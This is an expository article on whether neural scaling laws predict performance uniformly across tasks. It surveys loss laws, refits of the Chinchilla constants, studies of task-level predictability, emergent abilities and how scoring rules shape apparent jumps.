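# Do scaling laws hold uniformly across tasks?

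## What does a scaling law predict?

Neural scaling laws are formulas, fitted to experiments, that relate a neural network's error to the resources used to train it. For language models, those resources are the number of parameters, the amount of text and the amount of computation, and the error falls smoothly as all three grow. Developers use the formulas to decide how large a model to train before they pay for it. The error is an average over a large amount of text. Users mostly care about specific abilities, such as writing a working program or answering a medical question, and a smooth fall in the average does not guarantee that any of these abilities will improve smoothly.

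A language model does next-token prediction, which means it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the network. During pretraining, an algorithm runs the network over a very large body of text and adjusts the parameters to raise the probabilities of the tokens that came next. Post-training is all the training after that, including instruction tuning, which uses examples of requests and good answers, and reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm rewards the model's good attempts at a task. Researchers count computation in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each a single addition or multiplication. "Scale" covers parameters, training data and training computation together, while "size" means parameters only.

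Pretraining loss measures a model's prediction error on text held out of training. It is the average of −ln p over the tokens in that text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in ten would have a loss of 2.30 nats. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here 10, as if the model were choosing among ten equally likely tokens each time. Lower values of both mean better predictions.

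A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or problems with a scoring rule. Its chance level is the score expected from random guessing, which is 25% on questions with four options.

### The two loss laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. Where data and training time were ample, the loss followed a power law in the number of parameters N:

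L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

N_c is a fitted constant, about 8.8 × 10^13, that depends on how the text is tokenized and has no deeper meaning. The exponent matters more because it means that each doubling of N multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, regardless of the starting value of N. Similar laws held for the number of training tokens (exponent 0.095) and, when the compute budget was divided well, for compute (exponent 0.050). Whether the network was deep and narrow or shallow and wide made very little difference to the loss.

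Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a different form to more than 400 models, the largest above 16 billion parameters:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here L is the pretraining loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. The term A/N^a is the penalty for having only N parameters, and B/D^b is the penalty for training on only D tokens. A and B set how big the two penalties are, and the exponents a and b set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

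Take a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens, then multiply both by ten.

| | 1 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens | 10 billion parameters, 200 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| A/N^0.34 | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| B/D^0.28 | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| Loss | 2.58 | 2.13 |
| Perplexity | 13.2 | 8.4 |
| Training FLOPs | 1.2 × 10^20 | 1.2 × 10^22 |

The last row uses Kaplan and colleagues' standard approximation that training takes about 6 FLOPs per parameter per token, or C ≈ 6ND. Using a hundred times the computation lowers the loss by 0.45 and roughly halves the part that training can remove. Another hundredfold increase would bring the loss to about 1.91, a further drop of only 0.22. The law therefore predicts that the loss keeps falling as computation grows, but that each hundredfold increase lowers it by about half as much as the one before.

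The same formula can be used to choose how to split a fixed amount of computation, C, between parameters and tokens. More parameters mean fewer tokens, and the compute-optimal split is the one that gives the lowest loss. Kaplan and colleagues had put most of any increase in computation into parameters. For ten times the computation, they used about 5.5 times the parameters and 1.8 times the tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both should grow in equal proportion, at around 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio in the example above. Following earlier work, *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) attributes the disagreement to choices of method that distort results most for small models. These choices are whether to count the parameters that encode the vocabulary, how long to warm up the learning rate, and how carefully to tune each run.

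### How firm the constants are

*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) revised the 2022 constants by refitting the law to 240 of the original data points, recovered from a published figure. The new values are E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2085, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366. They differ from the 2022 values partly because the published exponents were rounded and partly because the original optimizer had stopped too early, as the original team confirmed. A separate refit in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) gave nearly the same values.

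The correction hardly changes the worked example, where the new constants give 2.53 and 2.13. It matters more for predictions beyond the data. The larger model's predicted loss is 0.44 above the floor under the old fit but only 0.31 under the new one. The old parametric fit also implied about 70 tokens per parameter, at odds with the team's other two methods, while the refit gives about 20. That figure looks solid, since Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found three possible readings of the original parameter counts, up to 15% apart, and the ratio stayed near 20 under all of them.

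The equation's form is an approximation that adds the two penalties as if they were independent. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) shows that this works well in the middle of the range but is off by several percent when parameters and data are badly out of balance, as when a small model trains on a very large amount of text. The paper raises the sum of the two penalties to a fitted power k, which cut the prediction error by a factor of 1.5 to 3. Setting k = 1 gives the 2022 law.

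Long extrapolations are less reliable still, so even the loss is predictable only over a limited distance. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four published sets of training runs and searched for alternative constants that fitted each set at least as well as those found by the standard procedure. They then extended the curves to 300 times the largest training computation in the data. Between the extreme fits, estimates of the computation needed to reach a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146, depending on the dataset. Some of that spread reflects poor optimization rather than real ambiguity, but a single fitted curve shows none of it.

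### From average loss to a task score

The loss behaves uniformly across broad kinds of text. Kaplan and colleagues trained models only on web pages, then measured the loss on books, Wikipedia and other collections. The loss fell in parallel on all of them, with a roughly constant offset.

The overall loss is an average over tokens, so it can hide large changes on rare ones. Suppose one token in ten thousand depends on a particular skill, and a larger model cuts the loss on those tokens from 5 to zero. The overall loss falls by only 0.0005. Kaplan and colleagues put the variation between runs that differ only in their random seed at about 0.02, forty times as much, so a model could gain or lose the skill entirely without visibly changing the loss curve.

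Predicting a benchmark score from loss therefore takes a second step, which the loss law doesn't cover. This step is difficult partly because scores have a floor and a ceiling. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) models scores as an S-shaped function of a model's general capability. Models of very different ability can all score near the floor on a test that is far too hard, or near the ceiling on one that is far too easy, so scores are informative only between these extremes.

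On this second step, Lourie and colleagues cite more hopeful evidence that models with the same pretraining loss have the same capabilities, even across architectures, as long as the pretraining data stay fixed. If so, the loss determines the task scores, but researchers may still be unable to work out the mapping in advance. Keeping the data fixed is also a demanding condition, because developers change their data all the time.

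A 2022 comparison shows how the second step can work. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their law by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took the same computing budget as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. The formula gives a loss of 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla, a difference of about 0.06 before rounding. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects, average accuracy rose from 60.0% to 67.6%. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects, the same in two, and worse in four: college mathematics, econometrics, moral scenarios and formal logic. Some subjects have only about a hundred questions, so a small deficit could be noise. The two models also differed in optimizer, tokenizer and data mixture, so the comparison is an imperfect test of the law. Still, a small drop in predicted loss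 went with large gains on some tasks and none on others.

### Three meanings of "uniform"

Whether scaling is uniform across tasks depends on which of three claims is meant, and people often slide between them.

Some tasks reliably get worse with scale, a pattern called inverse scaling. One such task is enough to refute the claim that every task improves with scale. The four subjects on which Chinchilla did worse than Gopher are at most weak evidence of inverse scaling, because the two models used the same amount of training compute and differed mainly in how they divided it between model size and training data.

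Uniform scaling could also mean that all tasks improve at similar rates. The Chinchilla comparison is evidence against this. Accuracy on RACE-h, a reading comprehension test, rose from 71.6% to 82.3%, while accuracy on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, was 81.8% for both models. However, which task improves faster can depend on the unit of measurement. An increase from 50% to 60% is larger in percentage points than one from 90% to 98%, but the second removes four-fifths of the errors and the first only one-fifth. For this reason, many researchers use log-odds, ln(score / (1 − score)), on which the second gain is about four times the first.

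For forecasting, the most important claim is that every task improves predictably, so that a curve fitted to small models can predict a large model's score. Testing this requires a series of models rather than just two. Drawing on earlier work, Lourie and colleagues report that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably.

Some of these claims can be true while others are false. Two tasks may improve at very different rates and both be easy to forecast. Performance on a task may also get worse with scale along a smooth, predictable curve. In the pattern called emergence, performance stays near chance and then rises sharply, so it improves with scale, but forecasts based on the flat stretch miss the rise.

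### Size is not the same as progress over time

Much of the public evidence about scaling consists of charts that plot benchmark scores against release date. Newer models are often larger, but they also have better data, better algorithms and more post-training, so these charts combine the effects of several causes.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the effect of scale from other influences on the performance of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They regressed the log-odds of each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, against its training computation, release period and developer. Ten times the computation raised the log-odds by 0.79, enough to lift a score of 50% to about 69%. Over the period, progress shared across the field raised the log-odds by about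 0.7, as much as a 7.5-fold increase in computation would. The computation used to train the best-scoring model grew nearly 5,000-fold, which corresponds to a rise of about 2.9. These results fit their conclusion that scale accounts for 80–90% of performance at the frontier.

Computation predicts scores less well away from the frontier. Across all 809 models, it explained only 32% of the variation in scores. Even within one developer's models, after adjusting for computation and release period, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th. The computation that major developers needed to reach a fixed, low score fell 50-fold. *Small models, big threats* (2026) likewise found that the model size needed for a given benchmark score had dropped about tenfold in a year.

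A later release isn't necessarily bigger. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* argues that OpenAI, short of time, focused on post-training a smaller model. GPT-5's gains over GPT-4.5 therefore shouldn't be attributed to greater scale, since scale decreased. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the group's capabilities index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models and reinforcement learning took off.

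The effects of better algorithms and greater scale also can't be fully separated, because some algorithms yield their full benefit only at scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at a modest target loss and 29 times as efficient at a more demanding one. Part of the apparent progress in algorithms therefore comes from growth in computing budgets. Mertens and colleagues' regression cannot capture this because it gives each period one fixed efficiency gain.

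Progress over time is uneven across tasks too. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) fitted the score that only the top 2% of models exceed, as a function of model size and release date. For recent models with 13 billion parameters, the fitted score was about 94% on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, and about 52% on MMLU-Pro, which depends more on knowledge. Better training has improved small models far more on MATH than on MMLU-Pro, where larger models still have a clear advantage.

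## How many tasks improve predictably as models grow?

### The early record

Uneven scaling appeared as soon as researchers gave the same tests to a family of language models of different sizes. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) tested eight OpenAI models with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters, the largest of which was GPT-3. Each prompt contained a few worked examples followed by a new question. The average score over many benchmarks rose steadily with size, but scores on some tasks barely moved. On WiC, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the largest model scored 49.4%, where guessing gives 50%. No model could reverse the letters of a word. On two-digit addition, the 13-billion-parameter model solved about half the problems and the 175-billion-parameter model solved all of them.

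DeepMind tested its Gopher models, which ranged from 44 million to 280 billion parameters, on 152 tasks. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) reports that scale brought the largest gains in reading comprehension, fact-checking and recognizing toxic language. The gains were smaller in logic and mathematics, although reinforcement learning has since improved results in mathematics.

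BIG-bench, a collection of 204 tasks from some 450 contributors, was the first large attempt to sort tasks by the shape of their curves. Srivastava, Rastogi and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond the Imitation Game*, gave each task a "breakthroughness" score, roughly the total improvement divided by the typical step from one model size to the next. A task that gains everything in one jump scores high. Gradual tasks tended to depend on knowledge or memorization. Breakthrough tasks often needed several steps, or had a scoring rule that gave no credit for a nearly correct answer. (Why breakthroughs happen is the subject of the next section.)

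These reports established that the patterns exist. They did not give the share of tasks that a forecaster could have predicted from smaller models.

### Does the loss itself fall equally?

Some of the unevenness might already be present in the loss. Kaplan and colleagues saw loss fall in parallel across different collections of text, but they tested only a few. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2024) measures perplexity separately on 546 domains of English text and code, including individual Reddit communities and programming languages. Models trained only on Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, predicted text from many of these domains unusually badly.

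Predictability varies between kinds of text too. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, trained models on C4, a collection of web pages filtered to keep only English, and tried to extrapolate their loss on other text. Predictions for code were often far off, while predictions for German were reliable. The filter makes German rare in the training data too, so rarity can't fully explain the poor predictions for code.

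The loss is smoother than task scores, but a forecaster still has to ask which text it was measured on, because the choice of text matters a good deal for predicting task performance.

### Forty-six tasks and six patterns

The broadest count of predictable tasks reuses the models from the same project. Gadre and colleagues trained 104 models on three web-based datasets: C4, RedPajama and RefinedWeb. The models had between 11 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and all but nine had 411 million or fewer. Each trained on between 5 and 640 tokens per parameter.

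They started from a suite of 46 tasks and kept 17 for their main analysis. To qualify, a task needed at least one model with about 154 million parameters that scored ten points or more above chance. They then related the average error rate on the 17 tasks, Err, to the loss L:

Err = ε − k·e^(−γL)

The constants ε, k and γ are fitted to a set of training runs. For a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on RedPajama with 20 times the computation of those runs, the predicted average error rate was off by 0.05% of the true value. The prediction was off by 0.14% for C4 and 2.9% for RefinedWeb.

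Predictions for single tasks were much less accurate. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a short description, the predicted error rate was off by 26% for the RedPajama model and by about 80% for the other two. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the predictions were off by 5% to 29%. The prediction for an average can still be accurate if the errors on individual tasks roughly cancel. Even that prediction depended heavily on the only 1.4-billion-parameter model in the fit. Without it, the prediction for RedPajama was off by 10.6% instead of 0.05%.

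In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined all 46 tasks. They plotted each task's score against the loss and sorted the plots into six patterns.

| Pattern | What happens to the score as the loss falls |
|---|---|
| Predictable | It improves along a straight line, once a simple exponential transformation has been applied to the loss |
| Inverse | It gets worse |
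| Nonmonotonic | It changes direction |
| Noisy | It improves, with a lot of scatter |
| Trendless | It shows no clear relation to the loss |
| Breakthrough | It follows an S-shaped curve, with a steep middle section |

Eighteen of the 46 tasks were predictable, which is the 39% quoted in the previous section. The other 28 fell into the remaining five groups and included tasks from well-known benchmarks.

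The other 61% includes noisy and breakthrough tasks, whose scores do rise with scale. They count as irregular because a line drawn through the small models' scores would predict the large models' scores poorly. The 39% is also a rough number. The 46 tasks are not a random sample of all tasks, and even if they were, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 26% to 54%. The paper sorts tasks by the shape of their plots, without a numerical cutoff, so another reader might classify a few of them differently.

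A task's scaling pattern can change even when the task stays the same, which makes it hard to classify tasks permanently. Lourie and colleagues varied the text used to measure loss. When they measured it on C4, models trained on C4 and on RedPajama followed the same HellaSwag curve. When they measured it on Paloma's sample of 100 programming languages, the C4 models appeared far better, reaching higher scores at a worse loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, the same change reversed which training set looked better. A likely reason is that RedPajama contains a lot of code. A model trained on C4 therefore has a high loss on code relative to its skill with English, which shifts its whole curve toward higher loss.

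They also compared ten tasks that appeared both in this project and in DataDecide, a 2025 project that trained models on many different datasets. For DataDecide they measured the loss of 200 saved models with between 20 million and 1 billion parameters. Three of the tasks illustrate how much can differ:

- CommonsenseQA was nonmonotonic in the first project and followed a clean scaling law in the second.
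- BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, showed a trend in the first project and none in the second, whose models covered too narrow a range of loss.
- MMLU rose in both, but with a different shape and a different amount of noise.

The two projects used testing software that differed in the number of worked examples in the prompt, the wording, and sometimes the number of answer options. For some tasks, one program listed the options and the other scored each answer as a continuation of the text. One version of SIQA, a test of social reasoning, had a wrong answer key, and the paper left that task out of its analysis. Testing differences and errors like these probably cause some of the published irregularities, but nobody has counted how many.

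### One law for twelve benchmarks

*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, December 2025) reported a much more favorable result. The team carried out 130 training runs at Apple, with models of up to 17 billion parameters trained on up to 350 billion tokens. Their main data mixture was 75% web text, 15% code and 10% mathematics. They tested the models on twelve popular benchmarks covering science questions, common sense, factual recall, school mathematics and programming.

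They skipped the loss and related each score directly to training computation. For models with 20 tokens per parameter, they proposed

−ln Q = A / C^α

Here C is the training computation in FLOPs, and A and α are constants fitted separately for each benchmark. Q is the score on a scale from 0 to 1. On a multiple-choice test, Q measures how far the model has come from chance to a perfect score:

Q = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

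The law resembles the loss laws in the previous section. Multiplying the computation by ten always divides −ln Q by the same factor, 10^α. The law has no counterpart to the floor E, because a perfect score is possible in principle.

The law gives an S-shaped curve when Q is plotted against the logarithm of computation. If u = A/C^α, then Q = e^(−u), and the slope of Q against ln C is α·u·e^(−u). This slope is largest when u = 1, where Q is 1/e, or about 37%. Benchmark scores therefore rise fastest when models are a little over a third of the way from chance to perfection.

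In WinoGrande, for example, each question asks which of two nouns fits a gap in a sentence, so chance accuracy is 50%. The published table seems to list transformed coefficients. If so, the actual values are α ≈ 0.2256 and A ≈ 77,500, which give the following curve.

| Training FLOPs | A/C^α | Q | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | 4.00 | 1.8% | 50.9% |
| 10^20 | 2.38 | 9.3% | 54.6% |
| 10^21 | 1.41 | 24.3% | 62.2% |
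| 10^22 | 0.84 | 43.1% | 71.6% |

Each tenfold increase in computation cuts A/C^α by about 41%, and accuracy rises by 3.7, then 7.6, then 9.4 points. The underlying process stays the same throughout, but extending a straight line through the first two rows gives about 62% accuracy at 10^22 FLOPs, roughly ten points too low.

To test the law, Krajewski and colleagues fitted it to runs with up to 6 × 10^21 FLOPs and predicted the results of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The mean error over the twelve benchmarks was 2.0 percentage points, ranging from 0.5 on SciQ (science questions) to 5.6 on GSM8K (school mathematics problems).

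These errors are easier to judge against how much each fitted curve rises over the held-out range. The SciQ curve rises by only about 3 points, so an error of half a point is less impressive than it sounds. The GSM8K curve rises by about 24 points, so a forecast that is off by 5.6 points still captures most of the gain. On HellaSwag, the error was 3.0 points against a rise of around 9. I think these forecasts are useful for predicting the direction and rough size of improvement, for computation budgets not far beyond those already tried.

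### How far the two results conflict

Krajewski and colleagues present their law as an answer to earlier claims that task scores scale unreliably. Much of the disagreement comes from what each paper counts as predictable. Krajewski and colleagues count an S-shaped curve as a success for their law, whereas Lourie and colleagues classify it as a breakthrough, which is one of their irregular patterns. Some of the 28 tasks they call irregular might well pass Krajewski and colleagues' test.

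However, forecasters can't use an S-shaped curve on a task that no model has begun to solve. The Apple fit leaves out runs that score less than five points above chance (two points for LBPP, a hard programming test), because their scores are too noisy. This is a reasonable way to estimate the curve, but on WinoGrande, by the curve above, it removes nearly every run below about 10^20 FLOPs. The paper concludes that extrapolation becomes reliable only above a threshold of computation that differs by task.

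*Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) covers the range that the rule excludes. It compares ten kinds of model, one next-token predictor and nine diffusion models, which learn to fill in masked words, at budgets from 6 × 10^18 to 10^20 FLOPs. Accuracy averaged over the ten kinds rose with compute on nine of eleven benchmarks. It stayed at chance on WinoGrande (50.8% at the largest budget) and fell on BoolQ.

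The WinoGrande result fits the Apple curve fairly well. That curve gives 54.6% at 10^20 FLOPs, but the diffusion models needed between 3 and 13 times as much computation as the ordinary model to reach the same loss, so their scores should rise above chance later. BoolQ is harder to explain. Its scores rose in one set of small models, showed no trend in another and fell in a third. Wang and colleagues dropped both benchmarks from their average, along with COPA, which has only 100 questions. This was reasonable, since a test that can't separate better models from worse ones doesn't help compare them. But when many papers do the same, published scaling curves look more regular than they would with the full set of tests.

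The choice of tasks also favors the Apple result. Its twelve benchmarks are popular ones on which models of this size make clear progress, while the suite of 46 includes many that were too hard for the small models tested. Only 17 of the 46 met Gadre and colleagues' requirement of ten points above chance. Lack of signal doesn't explain every exception, though, since CommonsenseQA met the requirement and was still nonmonotonic.

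A benchmark whose overall score improves smoothly can also contain subjects that improve irregularly. Krajewski and colleagues checked how well accuracy in each MMLU subject tracked accuracy on MMLU as a whole. The R², the share of variation explained, was 0.99 for sociology, 0.52 for abstract algebra, 0.24 for global facts and zero for professional law, though the zero may come from a failed fit. Scores are noisy on subjects with few questions, so these numbers overstate the real differences, but a scaling law for the whole benchmark doesn't necessarily hold for every subject.

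The two projects also cover different ranges of scale. The largest model in the 46-task study took about 6 × 10^21 FLOPs, roughly where the Apple team's held-out runs begin, and most of the others were far smaller. Both projects tested HellaSwag. Gadre and colleagues' predictions of its error rate were off by 26% to 80% when extrapolating by a factor of 20 from models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. The Apple law's predictions of its accuracy were off by 3.7% when extrapolating by a factor of at most 6.7 from much larger models. The two percentages have different bases, and the methods differ too, but the gap is large enough that range and starting point probably explain a good part of it.

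A factor of 6.7 is also small compared with the growth in training computation at the frontier. Over larger increases, the level at which a score stops rising begins to matter. When Krajewski and colleagues allowed the fitted maximum to fall below 100%, the error on HellaSwag fell from 3.0 points to 0.8. On WinoGrande the fit gave an implausibly low maximum of 78% on its scale, yet predicted the held-out runs about as well as before. The available runs were not enough to tell which of the two curves was right, though the curves would eventually be far apart.

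Finally, the Apple models shared one architecture, one training procedure and, for the main result, one data mixture. A version of the law with separate terms for tokens and parameters handled varying ratios of the two well, with a mean error of 1.8 points on held-out runs. Changing the data had a larger effect. When the team trained on C4 alone, scores on code and mathematics fell to chance, though the eight of twelve benchmarks that rose more than ten points above chance still followed the law. A benchmark's curve therefore depends on the training recipe, so comparing models from different developers mixes points from many different curves.

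The two results are compatible because they apply under different conditions. Once models have begun to solve a task, and if the training recipe stays fixed, the scores of somewhat larger models can be predicted within a few points. Across a broad suite that includes tasks where models score near chance, fewer than half of the tasks followed a simple line. Neither study gives the share of tasks that will be predictable for the next generation of models, since that depends on how many tasks current models already perform above chance.

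### How poor tuning hides a scaling law

Small models can also look irregular because they were poorly trained. Before training, developers choose hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters. In *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), Lourie and colleagues fitted scaling laws for loss to models with 4 to 34 million parameters, varying how many hyperparameter combinations they tried at each size. With 4 combinations no law was visible, and with 16 the results were still too noisy to estimate one. With 64 the law appeared clearly but extrapolated poorly, and it became accurate only with 256.

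Small models need more searching because good settings are rarer for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the combinations of settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random tries would therefore find at least one such combination 28% of the time for the smaller model and 73% of the time for the larger one. A researcher who tries four settings at every size compares poorly trained small models with fairly well trained large ones, so the resulting curve reflects luck as well as scale.

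Tuning probably explains less of the 46-task result than this might suggest. Gadre and colleagues searched over 435 small models before choosing their settings, although they then kept those settings for other datasets and token ratios. More importantly, the 46-task study plots scores against loss. A badly tuned model has a higher loss as well as lower scores, so if models with equal loss have equal abilities, it still falls on the same curve. On a plot of scores against computation, it would fall below the curve. Poor tuning is therefore a serious problem for laws that predict scores from computation, like the Apple team's, but a weaker explanation for why 28 tasks failed to follow a line.

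## Why do some tasks stall or jump while the loss falls smoothly?

Poor tuning explains only some of the irregular curves. Since 2022, researchers have proposed several other causes, including the scoring rule, the mix of questions in a test, chance variation in training, and the way networks acquire skills. The dispute is still open, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says it is contested whether new abilities appear suddenly.

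### The claim of emergence

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Its examples come from published results. On a set of arithmetic problems with two- and three-digit numbers, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until scores rose at 13 billion parameters (about 2 × 10^22 training FLOPs). Scores for Google's LaMDA models rose in the same way at 68 billion parameters (10^23 FLOPs). On MMLU, models trained with about 10^22 FLOPs or less did no better than guessing, while the largest GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla models, trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 FLOPs, did much better.

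The largest GPT-3 model scored at chance on WiC, a test of word meaning. The GPT-3 team suspected that the network's design or its next-token training was to blame, and suggested trying a different kind of model. Chinchilla later failed the test too. But PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter Google model of the same general design, scored above chance after about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOPs of training. A forecast based on the earlier flat scores, or on the GPT-3 team's explanation for them, would have been wrong.

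Wei and colleagues thought these thresholds could change, since better training data, for example, could let an ability appear at a smaller scale. They also considered whether the scoring rules were hiding gradual progress. On six emergent BIG-bench tasks, the loss on the correct answers was already improving at scales where the scores were flat. But they thought the scoring rules explained the jumps at most in part, because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, where answers can't be partly correct. The improving loss also gave no way to predict when the scores would rise sharply.

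### How all-or-nothing scoring creates a jump

A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring rule was the main cause. Suppose a model gets each token of an answer right with probability p, and the scoring rule gives credit only if all n tokens are right. If errors on different tokens are independent, then

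accuracy = p^n

The table applies this to a 20-token answer.

| Accuracy per token | Whole answer right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.08% | 6 |
| 0.80 | 1% | 4 |
| 0.90 | 12% | 2 |
| 0.95 | 36% | 1 |
| 0.99 | 82% | 0.2 |

The first and last columns change steadily. The middle column stays near zero and then rises sharply, although nothing sudden has happened inside the model.

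This is closely related to the Apple team's law from the previous section. The loss per token is −ln p, so the accuracy is e^(−n × loss). If that loss falls as a power law in computation, accuracy follows the same S-shaped formula, with the answer's length included in the constant A. A longer answer has a larger A, so its accuracy climbs at a larger scale, but the exponent stays the same.

Small tests make the flat part look flatter. At 0.70 per token, a model gets about one answer in 1,250 right, so it would usually score zero on a test with 200 problems. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo generated many more arithmetic problems and gave them to four GPT-3 models with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters. Even the smallest model beat chance on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. The same outputs improved gradually with model size when scored by token edit distance, the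 number of tokens someone would have to add, delete or change to correct the answer. However, four models are not many for judging how smooth a curve is.

They then looked at BIG-bench, where more than 92% of the abilities that Wei had labeled emergent appeared under just two scoring rules. One gives credit only for an exact match with the target text, and the other only if the model puts its highest probability on the correct option. That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how many BIG-bench tasks use those rules. In a more direct test, they kept LaMDA's outputs but replaced multiple-choice accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probabilities a model gives and the correct answer. The jumps disappeared.

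Researchers have created such jumps on purpose. In one experiment, small networks learned to compress and reconstruct images, and their average error fell smoothly with size. When the researchers counted an image as reconstructed only if its error was below a chosen cutoff, the ability seemed to appear suddenly as the networks grew.

The paper acknowledges that errors on different tokens are not really independent, and it leaves open the possibility that some abilities emerge abruptly. A practical objection is that a program with one wrong token may not run at all, so someone who needs working programs does see a jump. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) asks whether such an ability should still count as emergent if a finer measure shows steady progress. For forecasting, the finer measure matters more than the label because it can show early progress while the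 headline score is still near zero.

### Why multiple-choice scores are harder to predict

This argument fits long answers well, but many of the disputed jumps are on multiple-choice tests, where the model only has to choose an option. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces the steps from loss to score on such tests.

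For a multiple-choice question, the testing software takes the probability that the model gives to the text of each option, out of everything it could write next, and divides it by the total for all the options so that their shares add up to one. The option with the largest share counts as the model's answer. Accuracy therefore depends on the wrong options as much as on the right one. If the correct option of four has a share of 0.4, the model is right when the other three have 0.2 each and wrong when one of them has 0.6.

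Scaling up a model can even turn a right answer into a wrong one while the loss on the correct option falls. Suppose a small model gives the correct option a probability of 0.02 and each of three wrong options 0.01, so it answers correctly. A larger model gives the correct option 0.10 but one of the wrong options 0.15, so it answers incorrectly.

To measure how much this matters, the team tested five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they calculated the correlation between score and training computation across the models in a family. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions when the score was the log-probability of the correct option. When they instead divided that option's probability by the total for all the options, only about 40% of questions had a correlation that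 high. Converting these shares to right-or-wrong scores lowered the correlations further. Other benchmarks followed a similar pattern.

The Brier score did not restore predictability, because it too depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. So a continuous measure can smooth out a jump without making the score easier to forecast. Averaging over many questions doesn't reliably help either. Moving probability from one wrong option to another affects accuracy only when one of them is close to overtaking the correct option, so the changes don't simply cancel. The team suggests fitting a separate trend to each wrong option, which may be difficult because the probability of the wrong options varied by several orders of magnitude at any given probability for the correct one.

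This also affects how to interpret the improving losses that Wei and colleagues found before scores rose sharply. On a multiple-choice task, the loss on the wrong options may be falling as quickly as the loss on the right one, in which case the model is getting no better at telling them apart.

### Loss thresholds

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found flat stretches that remained after they changed the metric. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, and used twelve tasks to test copies saved throughout training. When they plotted scores against pretraining loss, each task's scores fell on a single curve regardless of model size.

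On eight tasks, including HellaSwag, WinoGrande and the reading test RACE, scores improved from the start. On the other four (MMLU, the Chinese exam benchmark C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K), scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. A further 28 smaller models, trained on at most 500 billion tokens, stayed close to chance on all four.

Du and colleagues repeated the analysis for MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures. The probability of the correct option showed the same threshold. The Brier score, where lower is better, improved earlier, but they argue that this early improvement did not show any knowledge. On a four-option test where each letter is correct equally often, a model that always gives option A a probability of 1 has an average Brier score of 1.5, while a model that always gives each option 0.25 has a score of 0.75.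 Neither model has learned anything about the questions. Only scores below 0.75 show knowledge, and those appeared only after the threshold. Du and colleagues suspect that something similar happened in the LaMDA comparison, where by their reading only the largest model beat random guessing.

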